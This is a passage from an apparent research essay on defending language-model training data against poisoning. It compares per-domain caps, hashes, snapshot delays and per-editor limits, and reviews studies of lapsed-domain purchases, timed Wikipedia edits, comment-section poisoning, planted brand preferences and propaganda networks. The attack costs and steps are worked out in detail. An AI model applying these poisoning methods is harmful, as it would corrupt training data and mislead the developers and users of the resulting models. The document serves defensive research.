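The closest example of a per-source cap in a published dataset is *RefinedGAW*, which keeps the source of every document so that users can "cap, reweight, or exclude dominant hosts". The purpose is to balance the corpus, and users choose any cap themselves. The Japanese corpus used a blocklist, which removes some hosts completely and sets no limit on the others.

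Common Crawl did not design its per-host limits to stop attackers, and they don't favour good text either. Across 5.65 million hosts, Ostendorff found a correlation of −0.08 between how completely Common Crawl had fetched a host and the share of that host's pages that passed a quality filter.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text, flag pages that accept anonymous posts and compare copies of a page from different crawls. They also suggest that website operators limit how fast people can post, which amounts to a per-account cap. Souly and colleagues call for defences that still work when the number of poisoned documents is constant, but they don't propose a cap.

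A first test could measure, without using any poison, how much worse a model becomes when a cap removes most of the text from large sites. This is the largest unknown that a developer could measure cheaply. Ostendorff proposes training models with about a billion parameters on text from different crawling policies, including the one that fetches the same number of pages from every host. Adding a few versions with different caps would show how much model quality is lost at each level of protection.

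## Attacks through a few large sources

A per-source cap makes the most difference when one source would otherwise give an attacker thousands of documents. Carlini and colleagues studied two attacks of this kind, one through lapsed web domains and one through Wikipedia's snapshots. They measured how much data an attacker could have reached and what it would have cost, without poisoning anyone's data.

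### Buying lapsed domains

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the maintainers from distributing the images. For example, LAION-400M, from the non-profit LAION, lists 408 million captioned images. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the images hosted there but not their captions, which are in the published list.

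Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in these datasets from two data centres in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed to find it, then checked whether a registrar would sell it.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
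| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to contain more lapsed domains, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because its developers had taken nearly a year to collect the image links.

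At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images, for 60 dollars a year, which is 0.15 cents per image. The price per image rises as the attacker spends more, and 1,000 dollars buys control of about 204,000 images at 0.5 cents each. Registration fees don't depend on how many of a domain's images the dataset lists, so the researchers ranked domains by images per dollar, and the best purchase is a cheap domain that used to host many images.

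They also tested whether so few images could do harm, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 images on buyable domains with the label in the caption and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. A model trained on this data gave the picture the wrong label in six cases out of ten, although each set of 1,000 made up only 0.00025% of the data. A second version tried to make an image generator's filter for unsafe content flag harmless pictures, and succeeded for nine pictures out of ten. Buying all the domains for either version would have cost at most $1,000.

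People were still downloading these lists years after their release. The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests to them. In six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched Conceptual Captions 3M and found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

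### What a cap does to the price

If a domain costs *P* dollars and the dataset lists *k* of its images, a cap of *c* images per domain makes the attacker's cost

$$\text{cost per poisoned image} = \frac{P}{\min(k, c)}.$$

Images beyond the first *c* in a domain don't help the attacker, who does best by buying the cheapest domains with at least *c* images each. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many domains the 60 dollars would buy. The next table assumes 10 dollars per domain, which gives six domains with 6,800 listed images each.

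| Cap per domain | Cents per poisoned image | Dollars for 1,000 images | Dollars for 0.01% of LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 10 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 410 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 4,080 |
| 20 | 50 | 500 | 20,400 |

A cap of 20 images per domain makes the 1,000-image attack fifty times as expensive, but that is still only 500 dollars. LAION-400M covers 5.6 million domains, so an attacker could probably find 50 lapsed ones.

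The fixed captions make the attack harder. Suppose 5% of a domain's captions mention apples. Without a cap, the domain supplies 340 images useful to the attacker, but a cap that keeps 20 images at random would leave only one on average. The cap works better if each developer applies it privately while downloading. If the maintainer applied it before publishing the list, the attacker could see which 20 images remained on each domain and buy the domains that suited the attack.

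A cap this strict would also discard most of the dataset. LAION-400M averages about 73 images per domain, so a cap of 20 would keep at most 27% of its images. In the later LAION-5B, many of the discarded images would come from a few companies. Knowing Machines' *models all the way* counts nearly 155 million image-caption pairs from Pinterest, 140 million from Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer. Nobody can buy those companies' domains for 10 dollars, so discarding their images does nothing against this attack.

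It would make more sense to restrict only the domains that have changed hands since the maintainer listed them. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), which is about websites that load code from other sites, proposes blocking requests to newly registered domains and notes that an administrator could adapt the rule to target domains that expired and changed owners. Applied to an image list, the adapted rule would set a cap of zero on those domains. It would remove very little clean data, because a new owner is unlikely to have the original pictures.

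Such a rule may be harder to enforce than it looks. Maven Central, a large repository of Java software, ties package names to domains. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined 4,053 of these names whose domains had lapsed and found that new package versions had been published under 547 of them afterwards. Someone had re-registered 290 of the 547 domains, and new versions continued to appear under 214 of those names. The company that runs the repository had said in 2024 that it disabled accounts tied to expired domains. It is still unknown whether any of the new versions were malicious.

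Text from Common Crawl is less exposed because the archive stores each page as the crawler found it, so someone who later buys the domain can't change the stored copy. The buyer can still publish new pages for the next crawl, and inherits the links from other sites that cause the crawler to collect more pages from the domain. A lifetime cap helps if the developer doesn't reset the count when a domain is sold, because an attacker who buys a domain that has already reached its cap can't use it to add more documents.

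### Hashes and what maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues recommended a different remedy, in which the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The downloader can then discard any image that doesn't match its published hash, no matter how many domains an attacker has bought.

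Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals. Checking hashes would have thrown away 62% of the available images. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

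Even so, hashes look like the better remedy for this attack. They kept 38% of the available images in a five-year-old dataset, and a newer dataset would presumably lose fewer. A cap of 20 would keep at most 27% of LAION-400M and would make the attack more expensive without preventing it.

Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. LAION computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 because of the study, and later used them to find and remove links to suspected images of child abuse (LAION, 2024). It says the hashes ensure that no unknown image can enter a dataset assembled from its links.

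That is true only for users who check them. Three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from one program, img2dataset, which LAION's *FAQ* recommends. The researchers added hash checking to the program, but it is off by default, according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page. The page recommends the check to anyone who wants "to be extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

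A hash also can't show that an image was clean when the maintainer computed it. LAION-5B drew on Common Crawl data up to September 2022, so if someone had bought a listed domain that winter, the March 2023 hashes could have matched the new owner's images.

Developers and researchers still use lists of web addresses. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that its developers also released as addresses. LAION's *Projects* page lists a newer dataset with 1.3 billion video addresses. *Theia* (2026) reports rebuilding 100,000 images from one such list with a program that checked whether each file had arrived complete and replaced dead links with others from the list. Those checks wouldn't catch an intact image from a domain's new owner.

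Reviewers of the 2023 study objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard integrity protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers train on the snapshots it publishes. Volunteers often undo malicious edits within minutes, so an attacker has to know when the snapshot program will reach an article.

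Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about an hour on average, when a given Wikipedia article would be copied into a snapshot. The English snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day, and the program that made them went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An article copied nine hours into one snapshot would therefore be copied about nine hours into the next. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start times but not the time at which each article was copied. The researchers could narrow that down by checking which edits had made it into the snapshot.

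They then used 18 months of edit records to measure how long malicious edits might last. About 32% of the edits that volunteers reverted had stayed up for more than an hour.

The attacker can fail by editing too late, after the program has copied the article, or too early, so that a volunteer undoes the edit first. For an edit made *a* minutes after the predicted time (or before it, if *a* is negative), the researchers estimated the average chance of success over *N* articles as

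$$A(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(a)\,S_i(a).$$

*L* is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest time at which the program could have copied the article, and 0 otherwise. *S* is the chance that the edit survives until the latest possible time. The best choice of *a* gave 6.5%. This is much lower than 32% because the calculation assumes the worst case for the attacker in both *L* and *S*.

The 6.5% figure is better understood as a success rate per edit than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how it is often quoted. To poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia, someone would have to edit each of its more than six million articles within about a day. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits and bans would probably prevent this. They also assumed one attempt per article, and an attacker who kept trying would have a better chance with each article.

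Poisoning a few hundred articles would be much easier. If each edit has a 6.5% chance of getting into a snapshot, getting 250 poisoned articles in takes about 3,850 edits. One account making 160 edits an hour would attract attention, but 200 accounts would need to make only about 19 each. Choosing articles that few people watch would reduce the number of edits needed.

Smaller Wikipedias are often more vulnerable because their snapshots are shorter and more predictable. The researchers repeated the estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

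### From 6.5% of Wikipedia to 0.27% of a corpus

Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% estimate to argue that poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining corpus is realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, and 6.5% of 4.3% is about 0.28%, which they report as "up to 0.27%". Their 100-billion-token sample was about 5% of Dolma, so the whole corpus has about 2 trillion tokens, and 0.27% of it would be roughly 5.4 billion. That is about 13,000 times as many tokens as the 250 gibberish documents contained.

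The calculation treats 6.5% of the articles as 6.5% of the text, which would be right only if the attacker replaced entire articles. Volunteers would notice that much sooner than an added paragraph. If the attacker's text made up a tenth of each article, the poisoned share of the corpus would be 0.027%. The estimate would also be lower for a corpus with less Wikipedia text. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, an earlier open corpus, so the poisoned share there would be 0.1% even if the attacker replaced entire articles.

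None of this matters much for an attack that needs a fixed number of documents, because a few hundred articles could be enough. Developers also often repeat Wikipedia in the training mix.

### Limiting editors instead of the domain

All English Wikipedia articles are on one domain, so a cap of 20 documents per domain would leave 20 articles. If an attacker had poisoned 6.5% of the encyclopedia, a developer could keep only about 3,800 randomly selected articles, less than 0.1% of Wikipedia, before the expected number of poisoned ones reached 250. Developers who exempt Wikipedia from a cap and use its official snapshots keep the articles, but this attack poisons those snapshots.

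A cap on each editor would affect the attacker far more than the encyclopedia. Wikipedia publishes its edit history, which shows the account behind each change. Suppose a developer accepts changes to at most 20 articles from any one account in the week before a snapshot, and uses the pre-edit version of any other article the account changed. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned articles then needs at least 13 accounts. Busy volunteers and maintenance programs would routinely exceed the limit, but no article would disappear from the corpus, and changes beyond the limit would only have to wait for a later snapshot.

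Accounts are free, so the developer could also set a combined limit for all new accounts. If accounts less than a month old could together change at most 100 articles in each snapshot, an attacker who opened a thousand new accounts still couldn't change more than 100. An attacker who prepared accounts months ahead could avoid this limit, but not the limit on each account. Nobody appears to have tried either limit on Wikipedia data.

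### Which remedy stops which attack

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the snapshots. Wikimedia could copy articles in a random order, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day. If volunteers take an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism and a snapshot takes 24 hours, this would protect nearly 90% of articles. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits volunteers catch from 50% to 90%.

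Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the study came out, but there is no public sign that Wikimedia has changed its snapshots since. A developer can get much of the benefit of a delay without its help by using an older snapshot and checking the later edit history for edits that volunteers undid.

| Remedy | Domain bought after hashing | Domain bought before hashing | Wikipedia edit that volunteers soon revert | Wikipedia edit that nobody notices |
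|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Random snapshot order | No effect | No effect | Stops most | No effect |
| Delayed snapshot | No effect | No effect | Stops most | No effect |
| Cap per domain | Limits each domain | Limits each domain | Works only by discarding most of Wikipedia | Works only by discarding most of Wikipedia |
| Cap per editor | No effect | No effect | Limits each account | Limits each account |

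Hashes and delays are better than caps wherever they work, because they can stop an attack completely or almost completely, while a cap only raises the number of domains or accounts an attacker needs. But a hash works only if the original was clean, and a delay works only if someone notices the bad edit. A cap doesn't depend on either condition, so it is most useful against poison that was there from the start or that looks harmless to a volunteer.

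How much a per-source cap helps depends on how many documents the attacker gets from each purchase or account. A cap of 20 excludes 99.7% of the images an attacker could poison by buying a lapsed domain with 6,800 listed images, but none if the domain has only 20.

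## Attacks spread over many sources

An attacker who knows about a per-source cap can spread the poisoned documents over more sources, with fewer in each. Under a lifetime cap of ten documents per domain, 25 domains could supply the 250 documents used in the gibberish attack. The cap's value therefore depends on how hard it is for one person to pass as 25 unrelated publishers, or to get text onto other people's websites.

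### One party, many identities

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several computers so that one hostile computer can't destroy it. The copies don't protect the file if those computers are all one computer using different names. Douceur argues that large open systems can't prevent such a Sybil attack in practice without a trusted authority to check that each participant has only one identity.

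Two strangers can prove they are separate only by doing something one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at once. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 100 participants. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and pass as any number of participants. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If each newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, an attacker with five accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like.

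For websites, the registration fee is the closest equivalent to a puzzle. Each domain requires a separate payment, so a given budget buys a limited number of identities. But the fee has to be low enough for an honest hobbyist, and anyone with more money can pay it many times. Douceur mentions ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, as an authority that some systems rely on implicitly to establish identity. The domain name system ensures that each domain has only one holder, but enforcing a per-source cap requires knowing which domains share a holder.

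*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that no universal solution has been found so far, except for a central authority. A developer can act as that authority for contractors it hires and pays, but not for the owners of 33 million domains.

### The price of extra domains

The attacker's registration cost is the price per domain times the number of domains needed under the cap. The table assumes a threshold of 250 documents and a price of ten dollars per domain, as in the earlier example of lapsed domains. The last column shows how many of Common Crawl's August 2026 pages each cap could keep at most.

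| Lifetime cap per domain | Domains needed | Registration cost | Most of the crawl the cap could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | $130 | 31% |
| 10 | 25 | $250 | 15% |
| 1 | 250 | $2,500 | 1.5% |

Lowering the cap from ten documents per source to one would add only 2,250 dollars to the attacker's costs, and would leave the developer with at most 33 million of the crawl's 2.14 billion pages. For the attack to cost 100,000 dollars under a cap of ten, each source would have to cost 4,000 dollars, which few ordinary website owners would pay.

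Besides registering the sites, the attacker has to keep them online, make their pages different enough to survive deduplication, and wait for a crawler to find them. A language model can write the pages cheaply. Common Crawl allots few pages to poorly connected sites, so the wait may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't need to own any domains if other sites publish what strangers write. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment would get from a web page into a training corpus. They searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive for comment sections. In the stored copies of pages that had them, they replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the text extraction and filtering tools used to produce the Olmo 3 data.

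| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five steps | About 0.13% |

The last three steps together let 5.5% of pages through. Overall, 0.13% of pages get through, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random.

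Most of those attempts would take almost no effort, because the attacker's program can immediately detect that a page has no comments. Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages would need a post. The attacker could reduce that number by running the public filters on each page first and posting only on pages that pass. Choosing pages this way would probably help more than revising the comment. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had got through, survival did not significantly improve.

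Other parts of the estimate favour the attacker. To avoid harming users of real websites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform. All three automated methods worked there, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. Real sites may have spam protection that doesn't show in a stored page. The calculation also uses pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler won't return after the attacker posts.

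Many sites require an account as well. An appendix to the paper reports that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or about 23%, accepted posts without one. The paper doesn't explain why that total is larger than the number of pages in the main analysis, so the 23% is only a rough guide. If the attacker could use only pages that don't require an account, 250 inclusions would take attempts on about 820,000 pages.

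The comments are also much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment. A 37.5-word comment has around 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the 420,000 tokens in the 250 gibberish documents. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' command backdoor failed with 250 documents of about 200 tokens. To match the gibberish experiment's volume of text, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, or about 210,000 posted ones, unless the sites accepted much longer comments.

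A per-domain cap hardly affects this attack because the attacker posts comments on other people's sites. The attacker can put one comment on each of 6,300 domains, and even a cap of one document per domain would treat them as 6,300 honest sources. On a site with 1,000 pages, a cap of 20 with random selection would give the poisoned page only a 2% chance of admission, but the attacker can avoid this by choosing blogs with fewer than 20 pages, where the cap removes nothing.

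Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no advertiser's text in any of them. This suggests that attackers can't easily use advertisements to poison the data, even though an advertiser's words appear on thousands of other people's pages. A browser fills these slots by running code after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the code. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run it, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text isn't part of the page itself, and the little text they could extract was not written by advertisers.

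Comments written in ordinary prose can also survive the rewriting that some developers apply to web pages. In one test, only 1.2% of documents kept their gibberish and trigger after rewriting, while a claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger meant to unlock them survived in only 6.7%.

### Planted brand preferences

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments could change a model by pretraining models of five sizes on web text that included a little praise for one company over a rival. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring the first company, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. A model's score is how often it gives the answer with the favoured name a higher probability than the same answer with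 the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, close to an even split.

The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs. The researchers measured this increase before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
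|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the 0.001% share, the effect before fine-tuning was larger in larger models. But each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share a larger model also trained on more poisoned tokens. The 65M model with a 0.01% share and the 709M model with a 0.001% share each trained on 260,000 to 290,000 poisoned tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively. When each trained on ten times as many poisoned tokens, their scores rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

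The effect therefore followed the amount of poison more closely than its share of the training data, even though this attack has no trigger. This is some evidence against relying on dilution to prevent planted preferences, but it isn't conclusive, because larger models may learn the preference faster, which would hide the effect of the extra clean text.

Fine-tuning removed most of the preference, especially in the larger models. With the 0.1% share, the 65M model kept about 40% of the increase and the 1.3B model about 14%. The poison in these tests had user and assistant labels that a filter could easily find. Without labels, as in a normal comment, the poison worked about as well before fine-tuning, but the 1.3B model showed no effect afterwards.

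The preferences planted by Zhang and colleagues did survive post-training at the same 0.1% share. The two studies used different training data and different tests, and neither explains why their results differ. The evidence so far shows that attackers could feasibly get poisoned comments into training data, and that these comments clearly affect pretrained models but have little effect on the larger fine-tuned ones.

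### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, may be aimed at training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes how the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the network's websites in February 2024. Later investigators counted 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network collects its content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes none of its own.

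The network's purpose is inferred. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) examined 108 of the network's newer domains and subdomains and concluded that it appears to exist to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic the report calls LLM grooming. In announcing the report, the American Sunlight Project wrote of a likelihood, not proof, that the content was reaching training data.

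The best evidence about training data comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council. The archive contained 37 articles from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If these pages survived filtering at the same rate as the raw pages behind the Olmo 3 mix, about 500 would reach a similar corpus, and probably fewer after deduplication, since the network copies its articles from elsewhere.

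It is unknown whether the pages have changed any model. DFRLab tested for memorised text by giving a large Meta model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether the model completed it. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test couldn't cover them. DFRLab's claim that training data "has already been compromised" therefore goes further than its evidence about Pravda.

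Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article was about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab also found archived pages without article text from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network. The text was missing because the network's sites load articles with code that the crawler doesn't run.

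A lifetime cap of 20 documents per domain would remove nearly all of Pravda's output. It would cut the 40,000 English pages to 20 and limit the whole network of about 190 sites to 3,800 documents. That is still far more than 250, but nobody knows how many articles it takes to change a model's answers about Ukraine. Far fewer might be enough for an obscure claim that no other publisher discusses.

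### What chatbots retrieve

Much of the published evidence about Pravda's effect comes from chatbots that can search the web, so it is hard to use as evidence about training. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 with 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives a third of the time, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Its title and summary attribute this to training data, but a chatbot could give the same answer after finding the story in a search.

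A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much less. The researchers tried 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to UTS (2025), an Australian university that quotes the study's figures. Alyukov and colleagues attribute many of these references to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds the propaganda.

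In two other cases, AI systems almost certainly retrieved the false claims from the web rather than learning them in training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, security researcher Schneier quotes a writer who invented a ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists on a personal website. Major chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, too soon for the page to have gone through crawling, filtering and pretraining. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search results falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the error partly to the software's tendency to invent connections and partly to a Reddit community that posts false stories to mislead AI systems.

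A cap on training data would not have prevented any of this, but the operator of a search-based chatbot can block a bad domain as soon as someone notices it.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks many separate people to take part, whereas the Pravda network is one organisation using many sites. According to Futurism, which relayed an article in The Register, the project feeds flawed code to AI companies' crawlers through links on volunteers' websites. The Register's source claimed that the project's members worked for major US AI companies. Nobody has published how many sites take part or whether any model has trained on the code.

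The effect of a cap would depend on where the code is stored. If the links lead to files on the project's own domain, a cap of 20 would admit 20 files however many volunteers added a link. If 250 volunteers each copied one file to their own site, all 250 files would pass any per-domain cap. Merging sites with the same owner would not help, because each site would have a different owner.

Recruiting that many people is plausible. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit community about data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, although following a forum is much easier than altering a website. The attack may need more than a few hundred files, because all the correct code in the corpus counteracts subtle bugs that have no trigger.

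### When the origin is hidden

A cap counts documents against the site where the crawler found them, which may not be where they originated. Suppose an attacker writes 250 press releases and 50 newspapers each publish five of them. The five documents from each newspaper fit within a cap of 20 documents per domain, and the developer attributes all 250 to real newspapers.

Press releases get into training data. DFRLab found that Meta's model could reproduce a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word. The release promoted a documentary about the Iraq War.

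Lawfare describes Russian campaigns that pass a claim through so many sites that search engines and AI systems pick it up from the wider web, with its origin obscured. Propaganda also appears on mainstream sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of them. The best language model did better but scored only 0.73, where 1 means finding every such page without a false alarm.

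Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, can be impossible to trace to a source. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that ordinary poison rarely passes into such data, but an adapted form can.

### Grouping sources that belong together

If a developer could recognise all the domains that one party controls, a single allowance could cover them all. Under a lifetime cap of ten, 25 separate allowances are enough for 250 documents. Suppose the developer correctly links a fraction *g* of the attacker's *s* domains and treats those as one source. The attacker then has (1 − *g*)*s* + 1 allowances and needs

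$$s = \frac{24}{1-g}$$

domains. Linking half of them raises the number from 25 to 48, linking 90% raises it to 240, and linking 99% raises it to 2,400. At ten dollars each, that last attack would cost 24,000 dollars.

The TildeOpen developers grouped sources by owner when they excluded the Pravda network's domains from their training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions. This amounts to a joint cap of zero for the network. It was possible because VIGINUM and others had already published which sites belonged together. A network that nobody has investigated would still get a separate allowance for each domain, and so would one whose owner moved to new domains.

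A shared internet address is another clue that sites may have the same owner, but hosting companies routinely put many unrelated small sites on one server, and an attacker can rent space from several companies. Douceur warns that a technical change that makes internet addresses easier to obtain can unintentionally undermine systems that treat an address as an identity.

The American Sunlight Project describes the Pravda network's pages as largely identical, so a developer who grouped domains that repeatedly publish near-copies of the same articles would have caught much of the network. The same rule would merge hundreds of local newspapers that print articles from one news agency. An attacker could also use a language model to reword each article so that the sites no longer matched. Grouping by text is therefore more useful against existing networks than against attackers who know about it.

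### Requiring age or links

A developer could refuse pages from domains less than, say, two years old, though this would also exclude every honest new site. At ten dollars a year each, 25 domains would cost an attacker only 500 dollars over the two years, so the rule would help mainly by giving investigators time to find the network before its pages are accepted. But the main English-language Pravda site had been growing since 2023 and would have passed a two-year rule by the end of 2025. An attacker can also avoid the wait by buying lapsed domains, as in Carlini and colleagues' study, unless the developer counts a domain's age from its last change of owner.

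Requiring links from other sites is a form of vouching, and it has the weakness Douceur identified, since the attacker's domains can link to one another. Counting only links from sites the developer trusts is better, but trusted sites sometimes link to an attacker's domains by mistake. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links on Wikipedia, mostly in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, to 162 of the network's sites. A rule that admitted any domain with a link from Wikipedia would have let in most of the network.

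### Treating comments separately

None of these rules helps against comments, because the site that publishes them really is old, independent and well linked. Removing comments before the cap applies would block the attack while keeping the articles on news sites and blogs. Only 3.4% of the crawled pages had comments. However, the extraction program would have to recognise comments reliably, and it could mistakenly remove useful answers from question-and-answer forums, where users write everything on the page.

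A milder rule would keep comments but cap their total number. If the developer admitted 100,000 comments chosen at random from 100 million, an attacker would need 250,000 surviving comments for an average of 250 to get in. At Graf and colleagues' survival rates, that would take about 6.3 million posts. Makers of comment software could also help by making their default settings stricter. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter defaults there could eventually protect most of them.

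### A joint cap on all unvetted sources

Random selection works across websites as it does within one site. The developer puts all unreviewed sources into one pool and admits a fixed number of documents from it at random. The expected number of poisoned documents is the number admitted times the poisoned share of the pool. If the developer admits 10 million documents, the expected number stays below 250 only if the attacker holds less than 0.0025% of the pool, or one document in 40,000. Splitting the same documents among more domains doesn't help the attacker, because the draw ignores which domain each document comes from.

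On its own, a joint cap lets the attacker fill the pool from a single domain. If the pool contains 2 billion documents, an attacker would need 50,000 of them to get an average of 250 admitted, and one automated site could publish that many in a few weeks. Capping each domain before the draw prevents this. The table assumes that a cap of 20 documents per domain reduces the pool to 500 million. It treats the Pravda network as 190 domains and assumes that all 3.6 million of its articles from 2024 are in the original pool.

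| Rule for unvetted text | Domains needed for an average of 250 poisoned documents | Pravda articles admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cap of 10 million | 1 | About 18,000 |
| Cap of 20 per domain | 13 | Up to 3,800 |
| Both | 625 | About 76 |

Together, the two caps make the gibberish attack about fifty times as expensive as the per-domain cap alone does, but 625 domains would still cost only $6,250. An average of 250 admitted poisoned documents is also too high to be safe, because about half of the draws would admit more than that, and the threshold could be only a little above 100. With an average of 70, a draw would be very unlikely to admit more than 100, but an attacker could reach that average with 175 domains.

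The joint cap is restrictive for the developer, because 10 million documents are only 0.3% of the Olmo 3 mix and the rest would have to come from reviewed sources. If the developer wanted half of the mix to come from unvetted sources, the joint cap would have to be about 1.6 billion documents. All 500 million documents in the pool would fit under that cap, and the only remaining protection would be the per-domain cap, which requires an attacker to use 13 domains.

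Keeping a hostile publisher's share this low is especially hard in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured state media's share of the FineWeb corpora, which reached 17.8% in Uyghur. State media isn't necessarily poison, but a publisher with that share would supply about 1,780 of every 10,000 Uyghur documents drawn at random. Capping each domain before the draw would reduce the publisher's share, but could leave too little text to train on in a language with few websites.

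## Guarantees counted in sources and in time

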